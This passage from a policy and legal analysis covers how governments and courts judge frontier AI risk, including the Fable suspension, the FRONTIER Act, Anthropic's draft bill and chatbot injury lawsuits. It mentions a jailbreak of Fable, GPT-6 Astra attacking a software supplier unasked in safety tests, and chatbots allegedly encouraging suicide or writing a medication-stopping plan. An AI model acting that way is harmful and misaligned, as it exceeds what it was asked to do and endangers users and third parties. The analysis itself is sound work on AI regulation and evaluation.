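The government's account is much shorter. It cited national security authorities, and when it later lifted the restrictions, it did not explain why or say what had made the model safe, according to Sexton. Officials may have had classified reasons, but almost everything known about their evidence comes from the company they acted against, which had an interest in making that evidence look weak.

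The restrictions ended on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that this followed private talks between Anthropic and the White House. Fable returned with new safeguards that limited its abilities and sent requests to weaker models more often. Nobody published a test showing that these changes stopped the jailbreak, or how much legitimate work they blocked. Chinese providers, by contrast, have to measure unnecessary refusals as well as forbidden answers.

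One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but not how often the method works, whether it can find serious unknown flaws, or whether it lets criminals do anything they can't already do with other models. Officials could have investigated these questions by trying the technique on many programs with known severe flaws, using Fable, GPT-5.5 and other available tools. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, suspending Fable prevented very little harm. The suspension would have been easier to defend if Fable had found many more serious flaws than its competitors.

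Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. That follows if no company can make its safeguards perfect and a single narrow failure is enough to withdraw a model. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

### Mandatory vetting or licensing in disguise?

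Third Way concluded from the episode that the United States should require vetting before release. Under Sexton's proposal, a model could be released only if an independent evaluator found it safe. The evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, or a private auditor licensed by the government. Developers currently submit models to CAISI voluntarily. Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to at least $100 million.

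His strongest argument is that the government already decides which models reach the market, but without consistent rules. GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable, and he asks whether a call about a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. He also suggests that officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Either way, the decision may have depended on who made the call, so customers can't learn much from it about the model's safety.

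Sexton doesn't specify how certain the evaluator should be. If the developer had to prove that no catastrophe could happen, existing tests would not be good enough for any very capable model. If it only had to show that testers had found no catastrophic ability, a weak test would help it pass. Some of his other conditions would make the uncertainty easier to manage. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and decisions to block a model would be temporary and as reversible as possible. Wrongly blocking a model would then do less harm than if the block were permanent, so officials could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

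Cato drew the opposite lesson about vetting. It called the existing arrangement a "licensing system in disguise", even though the White House, in its executive order on frontier AI, described the evaluations as voluntary and said they were not to be read as licensing. Cato opposes an FDA-style agency for AI because it expects industry influence, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. But it considers the informal system worse in some respects, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, and companies can see its reasons and challenge them.

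The Fable directive withdrew a model that Anthropic had already released, so it was not licensing in the strict sense. The company needed officials' agreement only afterwards, to put the model back on sale. Cato's better example is GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI reportedly delayed at the White House's request. Cato is less convincing when it infers from the Fable case that companies that refuse voluntary tests will face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in the tests and lost access anyway, which suggests that developers could not rely on the tests for protection.

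Third Way and Cato agree that Congress should replace this improvised approach with a predictable procedure, but they disagree about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Third Way would require developers to get a favourable evaluation before release, while Cato would limit restrictions to significant, clearly defined risks and place checks on the officials who impose them.

### The FRONTIER Act

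The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let a developer release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have either helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If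 criminals used Heron in a thousand separate attacks that each did $5 million of damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which may be broader than it sounds. A model already on sale could create a present risk of a disaster that is unlikely to happen this year, and the bill sets no minimum probability for the disaster. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the definition lets the government argue that it need not wait until an attack is close.

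The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a completed technical assessment. The developer would receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and share all the information behind the order. The Secretary would also bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

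A final order would need a written finding that gave its factual basis. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the order would also need a technical assessment that applied them. The order would last 90 days, and extending it would require a new finding. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. After one, a court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a fairly lenient test for the government.

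The bill would produce much of the evidence through audits and reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All developers of these models would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it, and regularly report risks from models they use internally.

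The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether their precautions are adequate and report at least every six months. To get a licence, the organisation would have to explain its tests and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a useful rule because models have outgrown tests so quickly. People harmed by a model could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, so it would usually have more reason to worry about losing its licence than about losing a lawsuit.

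These organisations would compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Heron has $5 billion of possible benefits and $500 billion of possible losses, so its precautions would be inadequate if the chance of disaster were above about 1 percent. Larkfield would have to respond in writing to the recommended corrections within 14 days, but the bill leaves later regulations to specify when a developer must carry them out. An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop the release. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

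### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress in the autumn, and Politico published the confidential text in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft's threshold for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

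The draft bill would require the Commerce Department to make its case for the order to a federal court, and would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This would protect developers against a hasty or politically motivated order, but the model would stay in use while the government gathered evidence and waited for a judge.

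Anthropic's draft contains many of the same duties as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review them regularly and tell Commerce about any imminent risk within 72 hours. Both proposals let developers pay for these reviews. But Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, warned that evaluators might compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If they did, Commerce could lack good evidence when it had to persuade a judge.

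Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since officials suspended Fable in June without going to court first. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Bullock also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done.

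The draft's list of dangers is narrower than the one Anthropic had published a few months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's June framework covered four catastrophic risks, including AI that speeds up AI development. The draft does not let the government block a model over that risk alone. A test showing that a model could greatly accelerate AI research would therefore not be enough to block it, unless the government could connect that ability to an imminent attack or escape.

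The table compares what each system needs before it keeps a model from the public.

| System | Who must produce the evidence | What the evidence must show | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Company | Model usually gives acceptable answers | Service does not launch |
| US directive of June 2026 | No public rule | No public standard | Model stayed suspended until officials relented |
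| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary case for an imminent catastrophic risk | Model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written factual finding of such a risk | Provisional order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk that satisfies a judge | Model stays in use |

### What each standard would have required in June

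Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to connect the Fable jailbreak to an incident that could injure or kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Officials would have needed evidence that the technique also worked on serious flaws in important systems and that attackers could use what it found, because a few minor, known vulnerabilities don't establish that connection.

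They would also have had to deal with Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same. Under the bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so the company could have argued that help already available from GPT-5.5 did not qualify. The government could have replied that a separate exclusion for public information applies only when a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model, and GPT-5.5 is a foundation model. The text does not clearly settle which argument would win. The ambiguity matters because nearly every new model shares most of its abilities with models already on sale.

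Even so, the bill might not have shortened the suspension. The directive was in force for 18 days. A provisional order under the bill could have lasted until late July. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first evening, the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide. The company could also have applied to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had to answer within 14 days but could have refused.

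The bill would have required the government to state in the order its preliminary basis, the restrictions it imposed and the conditions for lifting them. Congress would have received a copy within three days. If the jailbreak was easy to fix, Anthropic might have fixed it during the notice period and avoided a suspension. Anyone reviewing the decision later could have compared the evidence with the reasons given.

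The bill would also have barred officials, including the President, from using export controls to restrict Fable on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The ban might not cover a directive with a different security reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from a foreign government. If a letter cited only national security, it would be hard to tell which reason applied.

Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to go to court before anyone lost access. A judge would probably have refused the request on the evidence that Anthropic described. The government might have won if it had shown that Fable could find severe unknown flaws and that an attack was close. The draft's threshold is a risk of disaster, so a judge might not have had to think a disaster more likely than not, but published descriptions of the draft give no minimum probability.

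The imminence requirement matters more for slow or uncertain dangers. A 2 percent chance of disaster over a year averages about 0.04 percent a week. If the disaster could cause a $500 billion loss, this risk is a strong reason for better safeguards, but a judge may hesitate to call it imminent. A court could ask for evidence such as an attacker's plans or signs of an attack under way, and by the time such evidence exists, it may be too late to withdraw the model.

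### After the November elections

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach the floor in December. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the idea of independent audits in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

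Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, while Donald Trump remains President. Bills that Congress has not passed by then must start again. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict, whereas both original proposals would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

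Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the wording on state laws in its own draft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different approach to blocking models. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), under his proposal the government could stop a model's training or use when its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed testers would run compulsory tests, and companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release.

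Amodei's outline would make the decision depend much more on tests. Officials would have to show only that a model had passed a capability limit and that its safeguards had not kept up, not that an attack was close. Testers can often show that a model has passed the limit, but measuring whether its safeguards have improved enough is harder, as was clear from the argument over one narrow jailbreak of Fable.

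Other bills would use different evidence. Crowell & Moring report that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, so the evidence would come from harm that had already begun. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar models that meet criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when a person tries to shut them down. Officials could test for those abilities before release without estimating the damage a model might do, but the ban would apply even if the developer had good safeguards.

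## What must an injured person prove in court, and where does the evidence come from?

A court cannot award damages just because nobody knows whether a model is safe, although a licensing authority can refuse to license a model for that reason. The injured person must prove every element of the claim, usually by showing that it is more likely than not to be true. Lawsuits against chatbot developers in the United States since 2024 show what evidence plaintiffs can get and how developers contest it.

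### Three disputes over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to the company's chatbots. The suit alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did too little when he wrote about harming himself, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle this case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury will weigh the evidence.

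The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. A San Francisco judge has since coordinated their case with about a dozen others so the parties can share evidence. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12.

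The largest dispute concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she had opened another account. By November, survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district had 41 suits before a federal judge in California, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI replies that the account did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police. Its chief executive,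 Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not reporting the account, but no judge has yet ruled on the allegations.

The closest verdict comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### Duty

In a negligence claim, the injured person must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care. People generally owe this duty for risks their own conduct creates, but they usually have no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime.

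Courts make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who should know that a patient threatens serious violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, has invoked this duty. OpenAI answered in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

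The plaintiffs can also argue that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the same court held a radio station liable after teenagers racing to win its contest forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station had created the risk by encouraging the race. British Columbia similarly alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). The province needs the conversations themselves to support this allegation. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends more on what its reviewers read and wrote.

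A court could also reason that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing dangerous accounts. That would help these victims, but it might discourage other companies from reading flagged conversations, because reading an alarming one could expose them to a lawsuit. A court could reduce this problem by considering what a reasonable company would have found out as well as what OpenAI knew.

### Foreseeability and the developer's own tests

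A developer is negligent only if it should have foreseen the risk. The injured person usually does not have to show that the exact event was foreseeable, only the general kind of harm. The developer's own tests before release are often the best evidence of what it should have foreseen.

Suppose the hospital sues Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, over the December attack. Each of Larkfield's recent models had found about twice as many security holes as the one before. Larkfield had these results in March, so it could hardly claim that a cyberattack was unimaginable. An internal message from a tester who wanted more time would also help the hospital. The security results would be of little use to someone harmed by Heron's bad medical advice, because they concern a different kind of harm.

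In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a software supplier without being asked. If Astra did this to a real supplier, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the behaviour was unforeseeable. But the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters, so the company could still say it reasonably expected the filters to prevent an attack. The supplier would then need evidence about how well the filters worked and what OpenAI knew about them.

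Proving that harm was foreseeable can require less certainty than a licensing decision. A jury could reasonably treat a precautionary "High" rating as proof that the company had thought of the danger, even though the rating does not prove that the model has a dangerous ability. Careful records can therefore count against the developer that kept them. This disadvantage is limited, because an injured person can also argue that a developer was careless to skip tests its competitors run.

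Public admissions can serve the same purpose. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints cite whistleblowers and the company's own statements about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An injured company could use the same statements in its own suit to show what OpenAI knew about its agents.

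Tests on a model give little warning about what a particular customer will do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had reviewed the account. OpenAI points out that, from November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This is relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen an attack on that school. It is weaker evidence about the decision in June, because the decline had not happened yet.

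### Breach

To prove breach, the injured person must identify something a reasonably careful company would have done differently. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In the earlier example, Larkfield could have spent $50 million on safeguards that reduced the expected harm by $150 million. Omitting them would be negligent under this test.

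Few plaintiffs could prove those figures, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare attack that precisely. Lawyers therefore tend to compare the company's conduct with that of its competitors and with its own rules. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a developer used well-established safety practices. He compares this with a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or needed such a heavy car. A court would be unlikely to ask whether Larkfield should have built Heron at all.

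Courts can find an industry's usual precautions inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have brought them a storm warning, although most tugs had none. A plaintiff could use that precedent against an AI developer whose competitors were equally careless, but would need an expert to show that a better safeguard existed and would have helped.

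A company's own rules can show this more directly. British Columbia says OpenAI told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" in the Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not add a firm rule against helping with violence until December 2025. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The December rule came before the shooting, so that exclusion would not cover it. Its adoption could help show that the rule was feasible, but OpenAI could also say that it had acted before anyone was hurt.

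### When the design is the problem

A design-defect claim concerns whether the product was unsafe rather than how the company behaved. Courts must first decide whether the AI system is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. The judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. SCOCAblog urges California's courts to treat the features of social media platforms as products too.

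Plaintiffs have drawn the same line between design and content to avoid Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from many claims about what their users post. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees California's coordinated social media cases, wrote that a feature can create liability even if it led a user to harmful material. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot because its flattery consists of words, whereas infinite scrolling is separate from the videos it displays. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that the First Amendment protects its conversations.

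If the claim survives these objections, the injured person must prove that the design was defective, and California has two tests for this. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Jurors can apply it from everyday experience, so it is better suited to a claim that a homework helper encouraged a suicide than to a claim about how a coding model handles security flaws.

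The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, California requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. As in licensing, the company has to justify its product, but only after somebody has proved causation. Many other states instead require the injured person to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer.

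A case from October 2026 shows how a plaintiff might do this. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after stopping her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a plan that reduced her dose from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days. Their lawyers point out that users could not override the Model Spec's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance on medical advice had less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They argue that OpenAI could have set a firm limit on prescription advice as well.

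That is good evidence that OpenAI could have written the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, since OpenAI says its production models do not fully follow the Model Spec. It also does not show whether the benefits of a ban would outweigh the harm to patients who ask harmless questions about their medicines. Tests comparing the model's answers with and without the rule would help answer both questions.

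### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The injured person must also prove that the defendant's failure caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" that failure. Under California's jury instructions, the conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and it normally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

Wan's parents have unusually direct evidence for part of the causal chain. Her chat history contains the plan, her medical records give the dose she was supposed to take, and a test after her death found the drug at about one-fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that The New York Times found she had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times. But the parents have to show that she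 would have stayed on the medication, or reduced it more safely, without ChatGPT's advice. People with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medicine, so a neurologist would have to explain how much stopping it raised her risk.

OpenAI contests causation in the Raine case. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both claims could be true without settling the case, because a vulnerable person may be more easily influenced and good advice in some messages does not cancel bad advice in others. The jury would have to judge what Adam would have done without the messages his parents complain about.

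The claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends on a longer series of events that never took place. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was an 80 percent chance that the police would have acted on a report, a 70 percent chance that they would then have removed the shooter's weapons, and an 80 percent chance that this would have prevented the attack. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, so the families would lose on these figures. The evidence for each step would come mostly from police officers, doctors and relatives, and hardly any from OpenAI.

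OpenAI has a further defence because the shooter chose to kill. A deliberate act by another person can break the legal connection between a company's carelessness and the harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the company. Courts have often treated suicide the same way, with exceptions. But a crime does not normally excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. If Larkfield was negligent because it left out a filter against hackers, it cannot escape liability because a hacker attacked the hospital. The developer's tests therefore matter here too, as evidence of whether the crime was foreseeable.

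When nobody can reconstruct the individual case, statistics may be the only evidence. If AI multiplies the number of attacks by R, the share of attacks that would not have happened without it is (R − 1)/R. The table assumes there would have been ten attacks without AI and that nothing distinguishes one attack from another.

| R | Attacks with AI | Attacks due to AI | Chance that AI caused a given attack | Can a victim prove causation? |
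|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14 | 4 | 29% | No |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% | No |
| 2.5 | 25 | 15 | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 75% | Yes |

The developer would pay for none of the four extra attacks in the first row, but for all 25 attacks in the third, although it caused only 15. Courts could correct this by awarding each victim a share of the loss, but they do so only in unusual cases. The 40 percent increase in the first row is the effect that the largest biology trial estimated for laboratory tasks. If biological attacks increased by a similar amount, victims with no other evidence would lose, but a regulator could still treat the increase as a very good reason to restrict a model.

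Records of the particular attack can overcome this problem. If Heron's usage logs show that the intruders asked it to find a way into the hospital's network and used the flaw it found, the average effect across all criminals matters much less. The hospital would then have to show that the intruders could not easily have found the same flaw with another tool.

### Loss and payment

Finally, the injured person must prove a loss that the law recognises. Death and physical injury are the clearest cases. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a platform case in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because state law required physical injury for product liability. British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and for the emergency response. It can prove what these cost, but American courts often refuse to let governments recover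 ordinary spending on public services.

An injured person who wins in court may still not be paid. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, and people with unresolved injury claims usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. The company is now selling all or most of its assets under court supervision, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its bankruptcy is an example of the limited ability to pay that Shavell described.

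### What experts may tell a jury

Jurors cannot judge unaided whether a chatbot can worsen a delusion or whether a filter would have stopped an attack, so both sides call experts. In federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. Judges need not apply every factor. Since a 2023 amendment, the federal rules have expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

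The families in *Daubert* lost when the case returned to the lower court because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The table shows why the judges wanted that evidence.

An expert on AI can meet the first of these criteria by running the model again. If Wan's parents claim that GPT-4o encourages people to hide changes in medication from their doctors, an expert could give the same model many similar conversations and count how often it does so. The expert would need to repeat the test because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after Wan died, so the expert may need the company to provide the exact model, settings and instructions, since testing a newer version would not be enough.

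Error rates are more difficult. An expert who uses a capability evaluation to tell a jury that Heron could not have helped the intruders should know how often that evaluation misses that ability. The biology trial would probably have missed a model that doubled the odds of success, so a similar negative result would not reliably show that Larkfield's model was harmless. The hospital would face the same rule if it relied on a test that often gives false alarms. Many AI tests are also so new that experts have not agreed on how to run them.

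A regulator deciding on a licence does not have to apply *Daubert*. It can act on a worrying result from an unproven test, particularly if the developer bears the burden of proof. Regulators and courts could therefore both be right to treat the same evaluation differently.

California's state courts, which are hearing the Raine case, have their own rules, under which judges exclude speculation and require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that Judge Kuhl let most of the plaintiffs' experts in the social media cases testify about harm to young users if they tied it to the design of the platforms. That ruling should help the families suing OpenAI, although it followed years of research on social media, and chatbots have been studied much less.

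### Getting the company's records

Almost all the evidence about what a developer knew is in its own files. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. Through this process, called discovery, a plaintiff can obtain test results, internal messages, drafts of safety policies and usage logs that no regulator has asked for. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

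Discovery can also involve very large amounts of data. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Judges can refuse demands whose cost is out of proportion to the case and can order the parties to keep trade secrets and private conversations confidential.

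Reaching discovery is difficult because a plaintiff usually has to file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible first, and many of those facts are in the developer's files. The Tumbler Ridge families were helped by The Wall Street Journal's reporting on OpenAI's internal debate. The hospital in the Heron example may not know which company to sue, though it might find out from the police investigation or from logs on its own computers. If the intruders ran a downloadable model on their own machines, no developer would have any logs.

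The place of trial affects how easily the parties can get evidence. OpenAI wants the shooting cases moved to British Columbia, arguing that the witnesses and records are there and that a court in the province could compel them more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Both arguments have merit, because the plaintiffs mainly need OpenAI's records to prove breach, while causation depends on what the police and others in British Columbia would have done.

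Before suing, the province asked to see the shooter's conversations, and OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The parties are now arguing about whether the public may see them. OpenAI wants the full history to stay sealed because releasing it could affect the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district reply that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear the motion to move the cases and a request from the Journal's publisher to open the records.

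Regulators and other developers can learn only from what a lawsuit makes public. The *Garcia* settlement ended the case before a trial could bring the companies' evidence into open court. A settlement may be best for the family, but it leaves others with the complaint's allegations and few ways to check them.

### Lowering the burden in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes several of these rules. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person could not enforce the new directive directly against a private developer, but the country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

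The 1985 directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally.

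An injured person must still prove a defect, a loss and a causal link. But someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits for trade secrets. This matters a great deal in European countries without anything like American discovery. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply with the order, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume causation if the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically produces.

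A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. This helps most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact, not just think it more likely than not. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence.

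In Europe, a family like the Raines could therefore ask for the chat logs and the company's tests of similar conversations. If the company withheld them, the court would presume that its product was defective. The hospital in the Heron example could not claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. A patient hurt by the shutdown could claim, but would have to argue that a model is defective when criminals deliberately misuse it. It is not obvious that the safety people are entitled to expect includes protection against such misuse.

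In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which could have helped the hospital. It covered claims based on fault, including those brought by companies. If a claimant proved that a developer or user had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed that one caused the other. Claimants could also have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault remain under each country's own rules.

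### American proposals

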